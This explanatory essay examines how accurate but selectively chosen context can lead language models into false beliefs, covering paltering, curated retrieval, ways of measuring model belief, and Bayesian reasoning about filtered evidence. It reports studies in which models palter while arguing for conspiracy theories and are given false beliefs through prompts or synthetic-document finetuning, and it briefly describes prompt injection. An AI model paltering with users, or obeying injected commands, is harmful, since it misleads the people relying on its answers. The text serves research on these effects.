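# How selectively presented accurate context leads language models into false beliefs

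## How true statements can mislead a reader

A language model's answers depend partly on the text it is given, and that text can lead it to a false conclusion even if every sentence in it is true. People mislead one another in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a standard example. John and Mary are dating, and Valentino is Mary's former boyfriend. One night, Mary goes on a date with Valentino. The next day, John asks her whether she has seen Valentino this week, and she answers that he has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true, but it suggests that she has not seen him.

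John will probably conclude that Mary has not seen Valentino, though she never said so. That conclusion is an *implied claim*, a proposition that a text never states but that a reader is likely to infer from it. Here the implied claim is false, although Mary's answer is true.

### What a model has in front of it

A language model uses two sources of information when it answers. The first is what it learned in training, stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces. The second is its *context*, which is all the text it receives when it answers. Context can include a developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, documents the user pastes in, web pages and other tool results, and summaries from other AI agents working on the same job.

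Many products also use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which fetches documents from a collection and places them in the context before the model answers. A typical system splits the documents into passages, scores each passage for similarity to the question, and inserts the few with the highest scores. The other passages never reach the model, so its context is selective even when no one has a stake in the answer.

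A language model can answer some questions from its training alone, such as what the capital of France is, but it needs context for others, such as what late fee an attached contract sets. Cases where training and context support different answers are harder, and the model can follow the context even when its training is correct. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues in which misinformation, introduced over several turns of conversation, changed models' answers to factual questions they had first answered correctly. Whether a changed answer reflects a changed belief is a separate question. Xu and colleagues used false statements, while this section is about the effects true statements can have.

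### Curated context, paltering, half-truth and omission

*Curated context* consists of accurate statements that some process other than fair sampling has selected, ordered or repeated. No one has to intend harm for context to be curated, and examples include a lobbyist's briefing folder, product reviews from a user who pasted in only the favorable ones, and the output of a search engine that ranks pages by popularity.

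David Rothschild, of the Computational Social Science Lab (CSSLab) at the University of Pennsylvania, analyzed 200,000 articles that six American news outlets ran on their landing pages between 2015 and 2025. The outlets' choice and framing of economic statistics tended to follow their political lean (CSSLab, 2025). Right-leaning outlets published more negative articles on the economy while Joe Biden was president, and both Breitbart and the New York Times kept covering inflation extensively after it had cooled. A model that drew all its documents from one of these outlets could receive only correct figures and still form a lopsided picture of the economy.

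*Paltering* is deliberately misleading someone with true statements. Mary does this, as did President Bill Clinton when he said that "there is not a sexual relationship" between him and Monica Lewinsky, an example PsyPost takes from the researcher Todd Rogers. Clinton's statement was true in the present tense because the relationship had ended months earlier. Rogers and his colleagues ran two pilot studies and six experiments with more than 1,750 participants. The first pilot confirmed that people can distinguish paltering from both stating a falsehood and keeping quiet.

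Philosophers disagree about whether paltering is a form of lying. On the traditional definition, a liar must believe the statement to be false, so Mary isn't lying, because she believes what she says. Some writers, though, count any statement made with intent to deceive as a lie. A smaller dispute is over whether a palter must succeed in deceiving. Schauer and Zeckhauser, in a 2009 discussion of the term, said it must. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects that requirement, so on its definition Mary palters even if John sees through her.

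*Beware of deception* (Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) defines a *half-truth* as a partially true statement that intentionally omits details that would significantly alter its meaning. One example is an announcement that electronic gadgets are mandatory for India's 2023 electronic census. The missing detail is that the government will supply the gadgets, so nobody has to buy one.

*Omission* is the wider notion. Any context leaves almost everything out, so the term here covers only facts that would have changed the reader's conclusion. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, lists deliberate withholding as a form of deception separate from misleading true statements. In practice the two usually occur together, since Mary's answer would not have misled anyone if she had also mentioned the date. A half-truth leaves the fact out of one statement,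 while a curated context may leave it out of a whole folder of documents, none of which is misleading when read alone.

### Other routes to a false answer

Fabricated evidence can look much like curated evidence, but its statements are false. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, used GPT-4.1 to write false claims with invented supporting evidence, 4,800 sets in all, and had it rewrite the evidence until it no longer contradicted well-known facts. Seven models rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), and this material, known as MisBelief, raised belief in the false claims by 93.0% on average. Someone with the right records could refute such evidence item by item, but that wouldn't work on a curated context because each statement in it is true.

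In prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in a web page or email, such as an instruction to recommend a certain product, and the model carries it out when the text enters its context. This differs from selective presentation because a command is neither true nor false, and the attack relies on the model obeying it rather than drawing a conclusion from evidence.

A model can also invent a falsehood, which is commonly called hallucination. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites Air Canada's chatbot, which misled a customer about bereavement fares, and OpenAI's transcription system Whisper, which put fabricated content into transcripts of medical conversations. A model working from curated context may report every sentence of its sources accurately and still draw a false conclusion from them.

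### Why checking each sentence is not enough

The obvious defense is to verify every statement before a reader sees it, and some automated fact-checkers do this with formal logic. A language model translates a claim into a logical formula, and a separate program tests whether the formula follows from premises already verified as true. If it does, the claim is *logically sound* and the system passes it.

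Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that a fact-checker based on logical soundness will miss misleading claims because of how it is designed, since people routinely infer more from a sentence than it logically implies. For example, in "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her", the logical meaning of "and" is only that both halves are true. Readers also infer that the fight came first, and usually that it caused the decision. If John had decided before the fight, the sentence would still pass the check but mislead readers about the order of events.

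The main example starts from one verified premise, that tariffs for France will go up 10%. It follows that tariffs will go up 10% for either France or some other European countries, since "A or B" is true whenever A is. Readers take that sentence to mean that other countries may face an increase, which the premise gives no reason to think. It also follows that if interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up, because standard logic counts an "if" sentence as true whenever its second half is true. Readers infer that cutting interest rates would prevent the tariff increase.

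A stricter logical checker can reject inferences that people reasonably make. For example, people who are told that the Federal Reserve may raise interest rates by half a point infer that it might not. That inference is sensible, even though it is invalid in the standard logic of possibility. Chan and colleagues instead propose claim expansion, in which a language model lists the further inferences that human readers would probably draw from a claim, the logical checker tests those too, and the original claim gets a score based on how many hold up. They suggest this as a direction for research and report no trial of it. They also concede that the model might produce irrelevant or invented inferences.

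They consider the objection that people who want to deceive will make flat assertions and not bother with "or" and "if". They reply that automated systems could learn to write compound sentences that slip past a logical filter. They may be right, but the objection has little force against curated context, which can mislead without connectives. Ten flat assertions can all be true and still imply something false because of how they were selected. Expanding them one at a time would not expose the falsehood, since no single assertion implies it. A checker would have to consider the ten together and know something about the missing facts.

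### How far selected truths move people

In *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) used language models to write articles with either a positive or a negative frame. The articles contained either facts selected from mainstream media accounts, exaggerations, or outright fabrications. In a randomized experiment on human readers, the lies had a large effect on feelings and opinions, but no larger than the effect of the selected facts. CSSLab describes what looks like an earlier version of the study, with 503 participants recruited online. A sample of that size could miss a modest advantage for lying, but the result still casts doubt on the idea that a persuader needs to lie.

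*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested how conversations with a language model change people's belief in conspiracy theories. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then exchanged messages with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue either for the theory or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. When the researchers let the model invent evidence, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points on average. In a further study of 818 American adults, they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and arguing for the theory still raised belief by 4.55 points. Arguing against the theory under the same restriction lowered belief by 10.98 points, more than twice as much.

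The 4.55-point increase includes the 14.8% of conversations in which the model did not really argue for the theory as instructed. In these, it often began by laying out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Where the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the persuasive effect of the unrestricted version. Even with the restriction, the fact-checking system rated 5.9% of the model's supporting claims false, compared with 22.8% without it, so plain falsehoods could account for part of the increase. They probably don't account for much of it, because belief rose by 5.12 points in the most accurate quarter of the restricted conversations, about the same as in the whole group. Costello and colleagues conclude that the model palters, and they distinguish the *local* truth of each claim from the *global* truth of the conclusion the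 claims support.

Accurate material also reaches more people. Jennifer Allen, the lead researcher of the articles experiment, had earlier studied vaccine headlines on Facebook with two colleagues. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that misleading headlines that fact-checkers had not flagged were less persuasive than flagged misinformation, but far more people saw them. CSSLab estimates that, during the first three months of the American vaccine rollout in 2021, the unflagged headlines had 46 times the overall effect of flagged misinformation on willingness to get vaccinated.

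Readers have some protection against bad sources. In *Beyond Misinformation*, a set of recorded talks by Allen and Orchinik (2025), Reed Orchinik presents experiments in which people's tendency to assume statements are true weakened, or even reversed, in environments where many statements were false. Curated text gives readers little reason for such caution, because its statements are true.

All of these readers were human. Language models wrote the persuasive text in two of the studies, but neither study measured how that text would affect a model's answers.

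### Measuring how far evidence should move a reader

To say that a reader has moved too far, one needs a standard for how far the evidence warrants moving. The usual standard is Bayes' rule. It works with probabilities, numbers from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and it takes its simplest form when a claim H has one rival, its negation. The *odds* of H are the probability of H divided by the probability of not-H. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the observed evidence is if H is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then reads:

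odds of H after the evidence = odds of H before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Let H be "Mary saw Valentino this week", and suppose that John thinks this as likely as not, which makes his odds 1. Suppose also that Valentino would be ill in 1 of 20 weeks when the two met (0.05) and in 1 of 5 weeks when they did not (0.20). On learning of the illness, John calculates:

1 × (0.05 / 0.20) = 0.25, which is a probability of 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20

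His probability that Mary saw Valentino has dropped from 50% to 20%.

*Log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds, are often easier to work with because they turn multiplication into addition. John's log-odds start at 0, and the illness adds the natural logarithm of 0.25, about −1.39, so they end at −1.39. Evidence for a claim adds to its log-odds, and evidence against it subtracts. Contributions from several facts can be summed if the facts are independent of one another once the truth or falsity of H is fixed. If a curator withholds the facts that would subtract, the total comes out too high even though every number in the sum is right.

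John's own calculation has a similar gap because it leaves out Mary's selection rule, the procedure that decided which of the available facts she would show him. His likelihood ratio covers only how often Valentino falls ill. But John learned of the illness because Mary mentioned it in reply to a question that she could have answered with yes or no. The probability of that reply, both if she saw Valentino and if she did not, depends on her selection rule.

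## What it means for a language model to hold a belief, and how it is measured

The calculation for John assumed that he has a degree of belief, which Mary's reply can raise or lower. To run the same calculation on a language model, researchers must decide what counts as its degree of belief, and they have used at least five criteria. A model is said to believe a claim P if it says P, gives P a high probability, acts as if P were true, keeps to P when challenged, or represents P internally as it represents truths. Each criterion has its own *belief readout*, a measurement taken as a sign of what the model believes, and the readouts can give conflicting results.

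Philosophers also dispute whether language models have beliefs to measure. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives the easiest argument that they do, which is that models can name the capital of France, so they know it, and knowledge is a kind of belief. The paper then points out that not every state that represents the world is a belief. A person can imagine rain without believing that it is raining, and a model might likewise carry information without believing it. Goldstein and Lederman, quoted by Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer a test that avoids the question of inner states. Under this test, a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

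### What a model says

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes P if it consistently outputs P, or text that agrees with P, when asked about P directly. The model's answers are easy to collect and are what users see, but multiple-choice answers leave little room for nuance.

When a claim is only implied, a direct question can also prompt the model to form the belief that the question is meant to measure. A curated context never states the claim it suggests, so "Is this drug safe for children?" may be the first text to raise the matter. To avoid this, researchers can ask an open-ended question before anything names the claim, for instance by asking the model to describe the drug for a new doctor. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a related method in *Believe It or Not*. To test whether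 a model had accepted that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), they asked it about heat safety in commercial bakeries without mentioning the baking temperature.

Open-ended answers are harder to score. Slocum and colleagues had a second model judge the answers and dropped the ambiguous ones. The unmodified model declined to answer about half the time when asked about events dated after its training data ended, so the published rates describe only the questions it answered. An answer that leaves out a claim is also ambiguous, since the model may accept the claim but not treat it as relevant enough to mention.

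A third option is verbal confidence, where the model states a probability. Smolin and Wilder tested how well that number summarizes the rest of a model's behavior. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They collected 16 outputs per case, some probability judgments and some decisions. If a model has a degree of belief about a case, a single hidden number should predict all 16 outputs.

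For the most capable models, predictions from the hidden number ranked held-out responses correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, the stated probability alone captured over 90% of that predictive performance. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed a higher probability before acting when the prompt presented a decision as a bet than when it presented the same payoffs another way. Asking a strong model for a probability is therefore a reasonable default, but a model misled by one-sided documents could still be perfectly coherent in its false beliefs.

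### What the token probabilities add

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After a yes-or-no question, a researcher can read these off directly:

log-odds of P = log(probability of "Yes" / probability of "No")

Suppose a model with no added context assigns a probability of 0.20 to "Yes" and 0.60 to "No", with the rest going to other words. Its log-odds are log(0.20 / 0.60), about −1.10. With six true and favorable facts in its context, it assigns 0.60 to "Yes" and 0.15 to "No", so its log-odds are about 1.39. The facts have multiplied the odds of "Yes" over "No" by 12, and this factor can be compared directly with the likelihood ratio the facts justify. Log-odds also show shifts too small to change the written answer.

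The probability a model gives to the word "Yes" is an imperfect measure of belief, because the model may favor that word whatever the question. The answer a model writes can also differ from the one it rates most probable. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compared the two on ratings of general statements and found that Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable answer for 95% to 99% of items, while OLMo did so for as few as 58%. Some of this mismatch arises because a model writes a number token by token, and the most likely first token may not begin the most likely number.

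Belief is also harder to measure in models that reason before they answer, because a probability taken at the start may change during the reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate passages of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability after each. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which passage the model had written. They therefore distinguish the belief of a model, meaning its weights, from the belief of an *instance*, meaning the model together with a particular context. A false belief that comes from curated context belongs to the instance, so a new conversation starts without it.

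### What a model does

Economists often infer people's beliefs from bets. If someone can choose between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, and picks P, they presumably think P is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that this method doesn't carry over to language models, because a model cannot collect the dollar and may not care about money. Researchers therefore tend to set practical tasks whose right solution depends on P, such as writing software for an oven. These tasks come closest to showing the harm a false belief would do when the model is used.

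However, an action depends on more than belief, so inferring a model's belief from its action can give the wrong answer. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze drawn in text, where they knew the best move at every step. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and then chose that direction.

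A model's action can also match its stated belief by chance, so a raw agreement rate means little unless it is compared with the chance rate. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) examines games of hidden information. A random move fits a player's stated belief half the time in Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker, but only 12% of the time in Liar's Dice. In the situations where the models' moves responded to the state of play, agreement was 19 percentage points above chance for a Qwen model, 17 points above for a Mistral model, and 4 points below for an OLMo model.

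### Whether a model stands by its answer

Another test of belief is to challenge the model's answer. If a model drops P as soon as a user asks "Are you sure?", it seems odd to say it believes P. But the test is imperfect, because models also drop claims they have good reason to hold.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk 16 models out of five well-established facts, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They used social pressure and general skepticism about knowledge, without offering evidence against the facts. Some models accepted Barcelona as the capital after agreeing that they and the user were friends and that friends trust each other. Newer models held out longer, but in some conversations models still reversed their position on the tested facts or suspended judgment. A model's giving way therefore does not show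 that it lacked the belief. A test that challenges a model's beliefs needs a comparison, either with true claims or with another model under the same pressure.

### Truth probes

The remaining readout uses the model's internal activity rather than its written output. As a model processes a sentence, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Researchers record the activations for many true and many false statements and train a simple classifier, or *probe*, to tell them apart. They then apply the probe to the activations for a claim P. If the probe classifies P as true, that is some evidence that the model represents P as true, regardless of what it writes.

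Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling such a representation belief-like:

- *accuracy*: it is right about settled facts that the model should know;
- *coherence*: it gives consistent results for negations, combinations and rewordings;
- *uniformity*: it works in the same way across subjects;
- *use*: the model relies on it to produce its output.

Accuracy alone is a weak test of whether a probe detects truth. In earlier work, the same two philosophers took probes that scored over 80% on common facts and tested them with negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, which showed that the probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences rather than truth itself.

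Context also makes beliefs harder to measure. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that probes respond to supporting and contradicting sentences placed before a claim, as they should, but often also to context that has no bearing on its truth. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked a direction inside Google's Gemma 3 model that separates factual from non-factual answers. They replayed a conversation in which a chatbot convinces itself that chakras are real and then that it is a god. By the end, the direction had flipped for questions on that topic, placing false answers on the factual side, but it stayed roughly stable for general science questions. A story clearly presented as science fiction had much less effect.

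When a probe classifies P as true after a long context, the model may now represent P as true, or the probe may no longer measure truth in that context. Lampinen and colleagues also acknowledge that asking the question may itself change the activations.

### Does a prompted model believe, or only go along?

Suppose a developer's instructions state that cakes bake at 450°F, and the model answers every question as if that were true. The model may have taken the statement as information or as a cue to pretend. Most of the readouts above cannot distinguish these cases. A model that pretended consistently would pass even Smolin and Wilder's test, because all its answers could be predicted from one hidden number representing the belief of the character it plays.

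Direct evidence shows that the role a model is playing affects measurements of its beliefs. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the factuality direction shifted back and forth depending on which side the model was voicing. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) asked models how strongly they believed their earlier responses, first in the original conversation and then in a new one containing only the question and the response. For one model, 23 responses that a monitor had flagged as deceptive received belief scores of 0.776 in the original conversation and 0.559 in the new one.

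Slocum and colleagues tested how deep such beliefs go. They gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One method was prompting, for which they had another model write 20 highly convincing system prompts (a system prompt is a developer's standing instructions) and kept the one that worked best. A second method was *synthetic document finetuning*, further training on AI-written articles, textbooks and papers that treat the fact as true. They used 40,000 such documents for each fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

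Whether prompted with the false facts or trained on them, the model used them in practical tasks and in rough estimates several steps removed from the facts themselves, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. The researchers then challenged the false facts by telling the model to answer from common sense and not from what it had been taught, asking it to find the errors in text that agreed with the false fact, and having a second model argue against the fact for four turns. The prompted model often gave up the false fact, whereas the trained model mostly kept it, except for some of the most absurd claims.

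Evidence from inside the model is less clear. Standard truth probes classified most of the falsehoods as true, whether prompting or training had introduced them. Only a stricter probe, fitted on implanted truths, implanted falsehoods and ordinary facts, identified most of the falsehoods, and it still missed the most plausible ones implanted by training. Slocum and colleagues warn that the model may not disbelieve the statements this probe identifies as false, since the probe seemed to respond partly to how ordinary a statement was. Their conclusion that prompting leaves the underlying belief unchanged rests mainly on the pressure tests. Sokol's results suggest that a model abandoning a claim under pressure is weak evidence by itself, but the contrast with a trained model under the same pressure is more convincing.

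Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tested whether training could make a model believe false facts stated in its prompt. They trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document came after a prompt that stated its fact in a marked slot. They then filled the slot with false facts that were not in the training data. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning.

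On simple questions, this belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The original model sometimes went along with a fact in the slot, but it almost always said where the fact came from. Training also made the model more likely to keep asserting a false fact after the user objects. In conversations where the user objected twice, the original model still asserted the false fact at the end in 0.6% of cases, compared with 47% for the trained model. A further round of training, which rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt, raised this rate to 55%.

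Sutradhar and Roger also examined the models with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they point toward. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "wrong". Just after reading a false fact in the slot, the original model averaged 0.53 such words, compared with 0.01 after a true fact. The trained model averaged about 0.01 for both, so at least by this measure, only the original model registered the falsehood.

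The results have limits. The extra round of training rewarded almost exactly what the belief rate measures, so the model may have learned to stop mentioning its source without believing any more than before. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, had a belief rate of about 0.9 when responses citing the prompt were counted, but at most 0.2 when they were excluded, which suggests that it was mostly following the slot. Most of the test facts also came from the same generator as the training facts. Even so, the study supports the objection for ordinary models, while weakening the idea that text in a prompt can never produce more than play-acting. How deeply a model takes up its context seems to depend on its training.

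Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether models believe the claims they make while playing historical characters. A model playing Darwin, for example, will assert that a luminiferous aether carries light. For each of 15 personas, the researchers wrote false statements that the person would have believed and false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. They scaled the truth probes' scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also challenged the model on its claims and checked whether it reasoned from them.

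| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift toward "true" on the probe | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| A fuller course of character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The bottom row is a comparison case, *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on narrow harmful data makes it behave badly in general. Its figures are only roughly comparable with those in the persona rows because the false claims were about different subjects and included denials of historical atrocities.

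Prompting alone made the model identify as the character every time, but it too left the character's errors scoring far from truths on the probes. It did have a small, selective effect, since for all 15 personas the falsehoods the character believed scored as less false than matched falsehoods. Models trained on in-character answers defended true statements from the character's era 65% of the time and falsehoods 14% of the time, so a general readiness to back down doesn't fully explain the lower figure. A claim's probe score weakly predicted whether the model would defend it (a correlation of 0.21). Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that neither behavior nor probes can be trusted alone, and they acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds.

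None of these studies used curated context. Sturgeon prompted models to play a part, and most of the facts in the other two studies contradicted something the model had already learned. Curated context consists of selected true statements, with no instruction to play a part and no false sentence to reject. The claim it implies may concern something the training data doesn't cover, such as whether a particular supplier delivers on time. The closest case in these experiments is invented news from after the training data ends, which Sutradhar and Roger found their models tended to treat as true. The models could have been pretending, but a sensible reader also tends to accept news from a single source.

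A wrong answer can do harm whether or not the model deeply believes it. The prompted models in *Believe It or Not* used false facts in practical tasks without anyone asking them to defend those facts. A customer who buys from an unreliable supplier on a model's advice loses the same money either way, and few customers will challenge the advice repeatedly before acting on it. Depth matters more for correcting the error, because a deep error will survive questioning and a new conversation, either of which may remove a shallow one. It also matters whether the model names its source, because a phrase like "according to the reviews you pasted" gives the user a reason to look for other reviews.

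### Controls a sound experiment needs

Suppose a model reads ten true, favorable facts about a drug and then calls it safe. Researchers must rule out several ordinary explanations before they can attribute that answer to the selection of facts.

A model that calls a drug safe after reading added text might have called it safe without that text. To check, researchers ask the same question without the added text, which is called a *no-context baseline*. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), a study of incidental text, compares every response with such a baseline and keeps the task information and answer options fixed. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) makes this comparison separately for stated beliefs and for actions.

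Adding any text might also change the answer, because it lengthens the prompt and moves the question further down. Comparing against neutral text of equal length can rule this out. Sturgeon and colleagues replaced the biographical facts that evoke a persona with neutral facts of the same length, and in another version with shuffled facts from other personas. Neither replacement reproduced the effect. This control matters most for truth probes, because irrelevant context easily changes their results.

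A model that has become more agreeable will accept more claims, whether they are true or false. Testing matched true and false claims reveals this, because agreeableness raises acceptance of both, while evidence raises acceptance only of the claims it supports. Sutradhar and Roger paired each false fact with a true counterpart. Lampinen and colleagues balanced their questions by having a model rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became true, which keeps a habit of saying "yes" from being mistaken for knowledge.

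Multiple-choice questions should be asked with the options in both orders, because a model may favor whichever option comes first. Let b be the model's log-odds for P apart from this bias, and let s be the bias toward the first option. The measured log-odds for P are b + s when P is listed first and b − s when it is listed second. Their average is b if the bias is the same size in both orders.

Those controls show that the favorable facts influenced the model, but they don't isolate the effect of selection. Testing that requires different selections from the same pool of facts. A researcher could verify ten favorable and ten unfavorable facts about the drug, then build six-fact contexts that are all favorable, all unfavorable, or evenly split. Every context would be equally true and about the same length, so if the model's answers change with the mix, the choice of facts is responsible. The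 favorable and unfavorable facts should also be similarly strong evidence, or the favorable set may have more influence because it is stronger.

Even then, the model may have been right to change its belief. Six favorable trial results are evidence, and for a real drug nobody knows exactly how far they should shift a reader who already knows much of the medical literature. Researchers can avoid this problem with an invented world, in which they make up the drug, decide how often it works, generate the trial results and pick which ones to show. The warranted answer then follows from Bayes' rule, and the model has nothing relevant to recall from training. But an invented world is less realistic, and a model that recognizes it as fiction may treat the facts in it as part of a game. The weak effect of the science fiction stories on Gemma suggests that such a framing can change the result.

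## What an ideal reasoner concludes from selected evidence

Suppose each trial of a drug has a 0.7 chance of a favorable result if the drug works and a 0.3 chance if it doesn't. A reader initially thinks these two possibilities are equally likely and knows that researchers have run ten independent trials. An advocate for the drug, who never lies, shows the reader three trials, all favorable. The reader's probability that the drug works should now be 93%, 62% or 3%, depending on how the advocate chose the trials.

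### The same three trials under three selection rules

Suppose the advocate picked three of the ten trials at random, and all three were favorable. The chance of three favorable results is 0.7³ = 0.343 if the drug works and 0.3³ = 0.027 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 0.343 / 0.027, about 12.7, so the probability that the drug works is 12.7 / 13.7, or 93%.

Now suppose the advocate looks through all ten results and shows three favorable ones whenever at least three exist, or as many as there are if there are fewer. The reader learns only that the ten trials included at least three favorable ones. The chance of that is 1 minus the chances of getting none, one or two:

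- if the drug works: 1 − (0.00001 + 0.00014 + 0.00145) = 0.998
- if it does not: 1 − (0.028 + 0.121 + 0.233) = 0.617

The likelihood ratio is 0.998 / 0.617, about 1.6, which gives a probability of 62%.

Finally, suppose the advocate's rule is to show every favorable trial, so the other seven must have been unfavorable. There are 120 ways to choose which three of ten trials succeed, so the chance of exactly three successes is 120 × 0.7³ × 0.3⁷ = 0.0090 if the drug works and 120 × 0.3³ × 0.7⁷ = 0.2668 if it does not. The ratio is about 0.034, and the probability that the drug works is 3%. In log-odds, each favorable trial adds 0.85 and each unfavorable one subtracts 0.85, so three successes and seven failures total −3.39.

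| Selection rule | Chance of this display if the drug works | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the drug works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three trials picked by lot | 0.343 | 0.027 | 12.7 | 93% |
| Three favorable trials whenever three exist | 0.998 | 0.617 | 1.6 | 62% |
| Every favorable trial | 0.0090 | 0.2668 | 0.034 | 3% |

If the advocate shows three favorable trials whenever possible, the strength of this evidence depends on how many trials the advocate had to choose from. If researchers had run only three, the advocate had nothing to leave out, and the evidence would still support a 93% probability that the drug works. With five trials the probability is 84%, and with twenty it is only 51%, because even a useless drug yields three or more favorable results in twenty trials about 96% of the time.

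If this advocate shows only two favorable trials out of ten, then only two must have been favorable, and the probability that the drug works falls to 0.6%. Two favorable trials picked at random would have raised it to 84%. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that* describes the same effect in a model where each argument is drawn at random from a bell curve. When the model allows for someone holding arguments back, a weak argument for a belief can be a good reason to hold it less strongly.

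### Conditioning on the choice to show a fact

The general rule is to condition on the sender's having shown these facts, and not only on the facts being true:

likelihood ratio = probability that the sender shows these facts if the claim is true / probability that the sender shows them if it is false

*Naive updating* skips this step and treats selected facts as if they had been drawn at random. A naive reader of the three trials arrives at 93% regardless of the advocate's rule.

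Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, uses a coin example to show that the conclusion a report supports depends on how the speaker chose what to report. The coin lands one way two-thirds of the time, and heads and tails are equally likely to be the favored side. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips were heads. If the speaker had planned to report those three flips however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favors heads. If the speaker had planned to report all the heads and nothing else, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favors tails. If the speaker had decided to report those three flips only when the full results made a heads-favoring coin more than 98% likely, the same report would justify near certainty that the coin favors heads.

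The best-known example is the Monty Hall puzzle, which *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) credits to Selvin and which Marilyn vos Savant made famous in her *Parade* magazine column. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers a switch to door 2. Suppose the host always opens an unchosen door with a goat behind it, and picks at random when he has two to choose from. He then opens door 3 half the time if the prize is behind door 1, and every time if it is behind door 2, so the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of switching. Naive updating only removes door 3, which wrongly leaves doors 1 and 2 equally likely. As Yudkowsky notes, the answer changes if the host follows a different rule. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has picked the prize, switching always loses.

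Grünwald and Halpern explain in *Updating Probabilities* that naive updating gives the right answer if the sender was equally likely to report the fact in every possible situation in which it is true, a condition statisticians call *coarsening at random*. An advocate who randomly chooses which trials to report meets this condition, but one who picks three favorable trials does not. If trials 2, 5 and 9 were the only successes, the advocate was certain to show those three, but if all ten trials succeeded, the chance of showing those three was 1 in 120. Seeing them is therefore much more likely when the record is poor than when it is excellent, and the naive calculation leaves out this difference.

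Grünwald and Halpern find that the condition holds rather rarely, and that it is guaranteed only when the possible reports never overlap. In one of their examples, two of three prisoners will be executed, and prisoner A asks the jailer to name another prisoner who will die. However the jailer chooses between names, naive updating cannot be correct for both of his possible answers.

The same rule completes John's calculation about Mary and Valentino. John took the illness as evidence that they had not met, and lowered his probability that they had from 50% to 20%. Suppose that when Valentino has been ill, Mary mentions the illness instead of answering "yes" or "no" 80% of the time if she saw him and 10% of the time if she did not. Multiplying by the chance that he was ill in each case, the probability of her reply is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 if they met and 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.02 if they did not. Her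 reply is twice as likely if they met, so John should have raised his probability from 50% to 67%.

### How much a one-sided case is still worth

A reader can still learn from an advocate's evidence. Yudkowsky warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered, and under the second rule in the table, the three favorable trials raise the probability from 50% to 62%. The advocate's conclusion, however, is not evidence for the claim. In an earlier essay, *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky imagines two box owners bidding for a clever arguer, who will argue that the higher bidder's box contains a diamond, so the arguer's conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more.

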